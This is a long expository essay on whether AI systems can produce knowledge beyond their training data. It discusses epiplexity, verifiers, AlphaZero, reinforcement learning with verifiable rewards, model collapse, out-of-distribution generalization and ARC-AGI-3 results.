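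They trained a separate model on each of five parts of the Pile, a large text collection, and compared the models on seven tests without further training. Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity tended to have better average scores, with a correlation of 0.88. This is strong, but with only five data points it barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Su and colleagues also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tests, compared with 42.8 per cent for an earlier selection method and 42.2 per cent without selection. For a model about a tenth of the size, the advantage over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs.

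*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a test in which small networks trained on the output of various programs before learning to predict Wikipedia text. Programs whose output had higher epiplexity tended to lead to better predictions of the text, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The unpredictability of their output made almost no difference. Epiplexity was less reliable for comparing similar programs. In two of the test's three automated searches for better programs, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one but led to worse predictions.

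These results suggest that epiplexity measures something useful about training data but is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a related measure called *logical depth*, which is roughly the number of steps that a nearly shortest program for a string takes to print it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and only has to copy it out. A long proof is deep if a short program can find it only by an enormous search and no other program of about the same length can find it faster.

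Logical depth measures computing time for a program that is close to the shortest possible, while epiplexity fixes the computing time and measures the program's length. Depth therefore doesn't depend on how much computing time a particular observer has. But it explains how a string can be valuable even though a short program would print it, since anyone who has the string doesn't have to do the computation.

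### What a time limit does to step 4

A defender of step 4, the claim that what is derivable contains nothing beyond the inputs, could accept all of these experiments and reply that the structure was in the rules from the start. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, gives this reply some support by observing that if a learner receives a simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the output given that code can collapse.

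However, the code helps only a learner that has time to run it. In the unrolling experiment, the short rule was available for every network to learn, but those with small budgets did better without applying it step by step. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work through them to perfect play. Step 4 holds if "nothing beyond" refers to what an observer with unlimited time could work out, but no such observer exists. For a person or machine with limited time, step 4 is false, because computation can produce structure that they couldn't get directly from the inputs.

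The data processing inequality still limits how much a learner can find out about a coin's bias from 100 tosses. The structure a network gains also isn't necessarily new to anyone else, since researchers had described the gliders of rule 54 long before these networks trained on it.

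## Where a system gets information beyond its training data

Step 2 of the argument leaves out random bits and the prompt, which can contain anything from a user's question to a laboratory reading. A system can also check its own attempts and learn from the results. How much this weakens the argument depends on what these sources can add.

### Random bits

A program that prints six random numbers from 1 to 49 will match next week's lottery draw about once in 14 million tries. When it does, it prints a truth that no training data contained, but nobody can tell before the draw which output will match. A defender of step 2 is right that random bits provide no evidence about the draw, however many a program uses.

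Random bits do provide variety. A language model that always chose the most probable token would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so asking again after a wrong answer would be pointless. With sampling, the attempts differ. If each has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1 per cent and k = 100, this is 63 per cent. A pseudorandom generator with a short seed would work as well as truly random bits. But a hundred attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one is right.

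### Verifiers

A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker, a game's rules or an experiment. Someone who guesses a factor of 3233 from the 16 primes below its square root has one chance in 16 of being right, and a single division checks the guess. The guesser then knows something new, although the division reveals nothing about the outside world. A closed system with this kind of verifier can find answers that its inputs determined but nobody knew. It can't find answers that its inputs don't determine, such as which lottery ticket will win.

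When right answers are rare, the verifier has to be very accurate. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so a system trained on the accepted answers would mostly learn mistakes. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended subjects such as language and the physical world, and that a model trained to act as a verifier can itself degrade. He exempts subjects in which a formal, executable system determines what is true. Board games are the clearest example.

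### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. It started with the rules, a network with random parameters, and this procedure:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, together with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each one follows promising moves to a position the search hasn't reached before, gets the network's value for it, and updates the average value of the moves that led there.
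3. The program chooses its move at random, favouring moves that more simulations tried.
4. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
5. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its values closer to the actual results.
6. The updated network plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent, but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations follow it because it leads to good positions. Training then pushes its probability towards 75 per cent. The next search starts with better guesses, so it can find still better moves. The results of finished games keep correcting the network's estimates of how good positions are, which stops its errors from reinforcing themselves.

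After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. After nine hours of training, it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Later chess programs, including versions of Stockfish that use a neural network, are stronger than AlphaZero was.

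Both programs were closed systems that began with no training data. Everything they learned came from the rules, the training procedure, random bits and a lot of computation.

### Language models that write programs for a scorer

Most problems don't have an opponent to play against, but many have an automatic way to score a proposed solution. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, combined such a scorer with a language model. The model received a prompt containing some of the best programs so far and wrote a new program. FunSearch ran the new program, discarded it if it failed, and otherwise stored it with its score. This cycle could run millions of times. The model's parameters never changed, so the progress accumulated in the stored programs.

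One of FunSearch's problems was the *cap set* problem. There are 6,561 points with eight coordinates that are each 0, 1 or 2. The task is to choose as many of them as possible with no three on a line, meaning no three whose coordinates in each position add up to a multiple of 3. The language model wrote functions that ranked the points, and a fixed program went down the ranking, skipping any point that would complete a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest that mathematicians had found contained 496.

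AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, could rewrite larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Newer systems have produced more substantial mathematics.

These results fit the account of verifiers. The definition of a cap set implied that a set of 512 points existed, but nobody had found one. The language model's training helped it write plausible programs, and the scorer picked out the few that were improvements. The method can't help where nobody can write a scorer, and it can stop at a good answer without showing that no better one exists.

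### How reinforcement learning uses a verifier

Developers also use verifiers to change a language model's parameters. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts each problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The *base model* is the model before this training.

A common version, called GRPO, gives each attempt a score that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the score as

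(r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of r over the group of attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those two scores about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero, and the verifier's marks teach the model nothing about that problem.

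The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites a proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answer. But a network normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so "can't" usually means the model won't succeed in any practical number of attempts.

### Whether the base model could already do it

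Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. For a single problem, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that any one attempt is right.

On a test with two problems, a base model might solve problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it might solve A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solve B.

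| Attempts, k | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the ninth.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one test and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the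 25 that the base model had solved, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern.

They concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more often without giving it new ones. Their evidence is strong for the models and numbers of attempts they tested. They also claimed that all of the trained models' reasoning was already among the base models' probable outputs, but they checked this by direct comparison on only two problems.

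Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion about 20 models trained from ones that already wrote out long reasoning. Yang notes that such models often run out of space before they reach an answer. For example, a base model that finishes half of its attempts and gets 80 per cent of those right scores 40 per cent. If it finishes 80 per cent after training and gets 85 per cent of those right, it scores 68 per cent. Yang's method attributes 25.5 of the 28 points gained to finishing more often and 2.5 to getting more of the finished attempts right.

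Yang then counted successes on problems where the base model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of those successes held up on closer examination.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a base model's text has to change for it to perform like the trained model. They had the base model answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the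 gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent. So in this case a small share of the token choices accounted for most of the improvement, and the trained model had lost some variety in its answers.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

The main evidence on the other side began with ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the reported expansion was greatest where the starting model was weak. That would explain some of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects in which base models were already capable. But Yang also tested a later ProRL model on physics. By Yang's main measure, the model's entire gain at the output length limit used in training came from finishing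 its answers within that limit.

*AuXSpec* describes a model with 27 billion parameters that learned to write formal specifications for programs. After 256 attempts, the version trained by reinforcement learning had solved 96.3 per cent of the test problems, compared with 85.7 per cent for its starting model. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. However, the gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained version had few problems left to solve. The starting model might catch up further with many more attempts.

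Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how training could produce new abilities. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it gets all five right 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 17 per cent of the time. It can practise the steps separately, so it never has to solve a five-step problem during training.

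Wang and colleagues tested this with invented systems of algebra, including one based on the rotors of a cipher machine. They trained the models only on single operations and then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 per cent became reliably solvable, which the researchers define as a success rate of at least 12.5 per cent.

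Wang and colleagues count these as new abilities, but 128 failed attempts don't show that a base model could never succeed. A model that succeeds on 0.24 per cent of attempts would fail 128 times in a row about 73 per cent of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

If attempts were unlimited, no training would count as adding an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a player who moved at random would make a given series of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ tries. An untrained network could therefore match AlphaZero's best play if it had enough attempts. Judged on a realistic number of attempts, AlphaZero plainly gained abilities, while most language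 models trained with verifiable rewards have mainly become more reliable.

This difference probably comes from the training methods. AlphaZero plays an opponent of equal strength, so at every stage it has a good chance of winning and always has successes to learn from. Its search also finds better moves than its network proposes. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has neither advantage. If that is the reason, a different training method might avoid the limit that Yue and colleagues found.

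Help from another model can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model had failed in 256 attempts or solved only after many. In each round, they trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed, but they could no longer solve 38 that the base models had solved, so the number unsolved fell by 188. Yue and colleagues likewise found that learning from a stronger model's solutions, known as *distillation*, expands what a model can solve. The teacher's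 solutions are new training data, so these results don't show what a model can achieve without outside information.

### Evidence from the world

An *open system* receives information from outside after its code, parameters and data are fixed. For the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, an open system could get evidence that wasn't in its training data by having someone toss the coin another 900 times. If the total came to 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range of plausible biases would shrink from about 0.50–0.70 to about 0.57–0.63.

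Information theory describes this gain exactly. If X is the training data, Z is what arrives later, and W is the fact in question, then

I(X,Z;W) = I(X;W) + I(Z;W|X)

The last term is the information Z adds once X is known. The data processing inequality still holds, but it now limits the system to what X and Z reveal together.

An ordinary prompt can supply information that isn't in the training data. Suppose a model's training data include a leaflet that warns against taking a certain drug with grapefruit, and a user mentions that a patient takes the drug and eats grapefruit every day. The leaflet doesn't mention the patient, and the user hasn't read the leaflet. The model has to combine the leaflet with the prompt to infer that the warning applies to this patient.

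Some tools, such as web search, cameras and laboratory instruments, can give a system new evidence about the world. Others, such as calculators and program interpreters, save computation but supply no new evidence of this kind. Zenil contrasts a language model that predicts what a program will print with a system that runs the program. This is a fair criticism of a model on its own, but a model connected to an interpreter can also run the program.

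A system that can choose its own experiments also learns faster. Suppose one of 1,024 water samples contains a pollutant. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. If the system instead mixes small amounts from half of the samples and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the pollutant. Repeating this with the half that contains it finds the sample in ten tests. The system can work out this plan by computation alone, but it has to test the water to get the ten results.

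The evidence then comes from the world and not from the machine, as a defender of the argument might point out, but the same is true of a chemist's evidence. If "inputs" includes everything a system will ever observe, step 5 no longer describes a limit set by training data. In practice, though, a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment, so what it learns from a conversation is lost unless a program stores it or developers use it for further training.

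### Model collapse

A system can also get worse by learning from its own output, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in a 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated over the generations, and by the ninth, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours from a prompt about medieval church architecture.

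*Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the finding as a loss of the distribution's tails, where the rare items are, followed by a drift towards a poor approximation of the original. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000, and each model learns its word frequencies from 1,000 tokens written by the previous model. The word has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in that sample. If the next model gives it a probability of zero, no later model will produce it. Real models leave some probability for words they haven't seen, which slows the loss, but they can't recover the word's true frequency from text that no longer contains it.

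Keeping real data prevents much of the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied adding each generation's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing that data. For linear regression, they proved that the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations when each generation replaces the data, but stays below about 1.64 times its starting value when the data accumulates. This matters because developers also use synthetic data on purpose, and Finzi and colleagues note that such data can improve a model's abilities.

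Zenil claims to prove that collapse is inevitable when the share of fresh real data falls towards zero. In his model, a share α of each generation's training data comes from the real world and the rest from the previous model. Leaving aside new errors, each generation multiplies the old error by 1 − α. With no real data, the old error never shrinks, and random errors from each round of training accumulate.

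The stronger claim, that a share falling towards zero always leads to collapse, doesn't follow. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the original error that remains follows the same sequence, so the error eventually disappears. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The shares fall to zero in both cases, but they add up to infinity only in the first. In a revised version of Zenil's paper, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim withdraw the claim and instead use a condition based on whether the shares add up to infinity. This condition covers only old errors. If every generation also adds a new error of the same typical size, a share that falls to zero isn't enough to keep the total small.

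### What separates improvement from collapse

Zenil also uses a more general inequality that covers new errors. If D is the distance between a model and the truth, then after one more round

D_new ≤ c × D_old + δ

Here δ is the error that the round adds, and c is the fraction of the old error that remains. Suppose that c is 0.8, δ is 2 and the two sides are equal. A model with an error of 50 improves to 42, then to 35.6, and its error approaches 10. A model that starts with an error of 5 gets worse, and its error also approaches 10. If nothing corrects old errors, c is 1 and the total error can grow without limit.

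A self-training loop improves a model only if each round corrects more error than it adds. The correction has to come from something that depends on whether the outputs are right, not just on how probable they were under the previous model. A closed system is enough for chess because the rules provide the correction. Correcting an estimate of a coin's bias or an untested alloy's strength requires new observations.

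Having a verifier doesn't guarantee improvement. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that a model's pass@1 in competitive programming rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps of a simple form of reinforcement learning, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The problems and the goal stayed the same, so the training method can undo the gains it produced.

Verifiers also don't preserve variety by themselves. A checker that accepts any correct answer doesn't penalize a model for producing only one kind. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes falling pass@k to the loss of solutions that the base model found only occasionally. This loss resembles the disappearance of rare words in model collapse.

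*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to use one. AlphaZero is an exception to this degradation, unless the rules of the game count as outside information. For language models, the survey's open question is how little outside information is enough to prevent degradation.

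## How models perform on inputs unlike their training data

If step 5 of the argument is right, a system should fail wherever its training data offer no guidance. Researchers test this by training a model on one kind of example and trying it on another. Models often fail these tests, sometimes badly, but a failure supports the argument only if it comes from a fundamental limit.

### What counts as out of distribution

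Inputs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the training distribution makes them very unlikely or impossible. One judges this for a set of inputs named in advance, such as "sums of numbers with more than 20 digits". If a draw from the training distribution would almost never fall in the set, everything in it is OOD. A single input's probability isn't enough to judge by, because almost any particular page of text has a probability close to zero under a language model's training distribution, even if the page is much like those the model learned from.

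A test can differ from the training data in several ways:

| What changes | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Many photographs of dogs, a few of wolves | As many wolves as dogs |
| Range | Days between 0 and 30 °C | A day at 45 °C |
| Combinations | Red circles, red squares and blue circles | Blue squares |
| Length | Sums of numbers with up to 20 digits | Sums of numbers with 100 digits |
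| Rules | Chess, Go and other known games | A game invented after training |

A shift in frequencies is the mildest change. Its inputs aren't strictly OOD, since they could all have appeared in training, but the shift can still lower a model's accuracy. For example, a model that correctly labels 95 per cent of dogs and 60 per cent of wolves is 91.5 per cent accurate when one animal in ten is a wolf, but 77.5 per cent accurate when half are. A new rule is the most severe change. A skilled chess player can't work out the rules of a newly invented game from chess alone, and has to read them or discover them by playing.

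### Four points and two curves

Suppose a learner's data are the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9), and someone asks for the value at x = 4. The rule x² fits all four points and gives 16. The rule

x² + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)

fits them equally well, because the added product is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 the product is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so this rule gives 40. Multiplying the product by a constant c gives 16 + 24c, which can be any number at all. The data do not choose between these answers.

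Most people would answer 16, since x² is the simpler rule, but the four points don't make simpler rules more likely to be true. Preferring simpler rules is an inductive bias, and a neural network may have a different one. If its only nonlinear step is to replace negative values with zero, its output is made of straight segments, and far enough outside the training range it follows a straight line. A network that continued the line through the last two points would give 14 at x = 4 and 44 at x = 10, where x² gives 100. More examples between 0 and 3 wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the architecture. Giving the network x² as a second input would work, because it could then fit the rule with one parameter.

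### No free lunch

People often cite David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem as a limit on machine learning. According to the theorem, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen if all possible rules count equally.

For example, a learner that has studied some labelled objects might have to label three new ones "yes" or "no". All eight possible labellings are compatible with the training data. Whatever the learner answers for an object, it is right in four of the eight. Its average score across the eight is therefore 1.5 out of 3, the same as it would average by tossing a coin.

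The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it allows one that does well on the problems that actually arise, because those are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible rules. Counting every rule equally amounts to assuming a world where each new label is a coin toss unrelated to past examples, and people couldn't learn anything in that world either.

Success on unseen inputs often does depend on a bias that people built in, as a defender of the argument might say. But a preference for simple rules isn't knowledge of any particular answer, since the same preference that gives 16 here would give a different number for different points.

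### Why "interpolation" is a poor name for the limit

People who claim that AI only fills in the gaps between known facts often say that neural networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. When each training example is a single number, interpolation means staying between the smallest and the largest. When each example has several numbers, it usually means staying inside the *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains all the training points and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the data are adults' heights and weights, someone who is 195 centimetres tall and weighs 50 kilograms could be within both ranges but outside the band.

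Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. An input is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its coordinates, such as height minus weight, is higher or lower than for every training example. With 1,000 training examples of 100 independent measurements each, a new example has an 18 per cent chance of setting a record high or low on at least one single measurement, and there are infinitely many other weighted sums on which it could also set one.

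One theorem concerns points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point is inside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest convex region containing them all) goes to 0 if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 1 if there are more. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and about 10¹¹⁵ for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 dimensions.

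Real images have regularities that points spread evenly through a ball lack. Balestriero and colleagues found that these regularities make new images more likely to fall inside the hull of the training images only if they confine the data to a flat space with few dimensions, not a curved one. When they replaced the pixels with 10 of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes from each image, 90 per cent of the test images from ImageNet were inside the hull. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30.

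These test images aren't out of distribution, since they come from the same collection as the training images, and networks label them well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the distribution doesn't change. So if "interpolation" means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, the claim that AI systems only interpolate is false for nearly everything they do.

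Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, defends the older view. He found that most test examples do lie inside the hull of the training examples in a network's last hidden layer, the final set of numbers it computes before its output. But he argues that the hull isn't the right criterion, because measures of how close an input is to the training data track accuracy better. Closeness seems a more useful way to describe the limit, but the limit isn't fixed, because training changes which inputs end up close together in the hidden layers.

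### Controlled studies

Nobody can easily tell how close a question is to the training data of a large commercial model. In a controlled study, researchers make the training data themselves, so they know what is new to the model.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to predict the outputs of mathematical functions. Each prompt listed some inputs of an unknown function with their outputs, then asked for the output at a new input. The training functions came from several families, such as straight lines and sine waves. When a test function belonged to one of these families, the network identified the family and predicted well, but it predicted poorly when the function blended a line and a sine wave in similar proportions, even though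 it had trained on both families. Adding blends to the training data would presumably have helped.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) studied problems that take many steps, such as long multiplication. At the time, GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right. Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results and counted how often the partial computations behind each result appeared in a model's training data. These computations appeared significantly more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong, which suggests that it was matching pieces it had seen, not following the general method. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. Connecting the model to a calculator removes the multiplication errors.

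By 2025 most leading models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment and then changed the task, the length of the problems or the format of the prompt. The written reasoning worked on problems like those in training but failed on others, and they call it "a brittle mirage". The failures after a change of format are the most damaging evidence, because the problem itself stayed the same. But these models had learned only from the artificial data, while a model trained on much of the internet has seen the same tasks in many formats. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training produces narrow skills, and is weaker evidence about broad training.

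Other experiments have had better results with new combinations and longer problems. Wang and colleagues had models practise only single operations in invented algebras, and the models learned to solve some problems with up to five operations. Unlike the models in the artificial environment, these models had already learned from ordinary text, and a verifier checked their attempts.

Changing a model's architecture can greatly improve its performance on inputs longer than its training examples. Transformers that learn addition usually fail on longer numbers, partly because they fail to match up digits that belong in the same column. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its position in its number. Their transformers, trained on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, added 100-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

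Finzi and colleagues found, in experiments with the cellular automaton rule 54 and with chess games, that the computing budget and the order of the training data can also matter.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can predict its data accurately without having learned the rule behind them, and this may show only when someone changes the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their positions very well. They then trained it a little further on a small dataset where the correct output was the gravitational force at each point of the orbit. Under Newton's law, this force is four times weaker at twice the distance, and a network that had been using the law should have needed few examples to predict the force. Instead, the formula that best fitted the network's predictions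 made no physical sense.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found several causes. One was that the original program divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are next to each other in space, but the network started without that information and learned only a rough map of the bins' positions from 20 billion tokens of training. On a scale where 1 means that a bin's position can be read perfectly from the network's internal numbers, the network scored 0.86.

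They replaced the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates, which need no map. But with these coordinates, small errors built up from one prediction to the next and sent planets into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training helped the network recover better from its own errors.

Even then, the network didn't fully learn the force. It had access to 100 earlier positions, and it appears to have fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton. One could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal numbers with a score of about 0.998, but the force with a score of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the latest two positions, the score rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

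Over short intervals, a network can predict a planet's next position well from only the last two by working out the force on the planet. A planet whose coordinate was 5 and is now 6 would next be at 7 if no force acted on it. If it is at 6.9 instead, gravity accounts for the 0.1 difference. With only two positions, the network has no long path to fit a curve to.

So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found wasn't inherent in transformers. But people who already knew Newton's law chose the fix. The networks with the longer view predicted more accurately, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred them. The successful network also didn't output an equation, and Liu and colleagues found the force inside it because they knew what to look for. They speculate that such a network would cope better with situations unlike any in its training data. Human astronomers, for comparison,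 had Kepler's ellipses for 78 years before Newton published a law that explained them.

### Games that come without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models that answer without extended reasoning still do poorly on these tasks, despite years of growth in training data. Models that reason at length first do far better. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

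ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. To check for similarity, they applied the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. If one program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

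Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public ones helps less. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them solved every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

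If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, it scores (h/a)² for that level, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, later levels count for more, and a run stops once the system has used five times the typical human number of actions. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes only the first, in the same number of actions as the human baseline, scores 6.7 per cent.

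These are scores on private games with the foundation's common *harness*, the software that passes each position to the model and each action back to the game:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from an April revision, which compares models with a human player nearer the middle of the ranking. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at release, when the baseline was the second-best human player. The models scored close to zero against both baselines.

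Some of the early failures were what a sceptic would expect. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on mirror reflection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept raising the possibility that the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.7 tended instead to settle on one wrong theory of a game.

Other failures came from the harness. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model's parameters. The Decoder's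 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they weren't developed for the test and are available to every customer.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest the same. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 per cent on private games with the common harness, where it had to choose which notes to carry forward, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between turns. With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. With the common harness, it scored higher with its reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than on the lowest reasoning setting (17.5 per cent). This may be because, without private reasoning, it put more of what it worked out into the notes that the harness kept.

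### Whether practice on similar puzzles explains the rise

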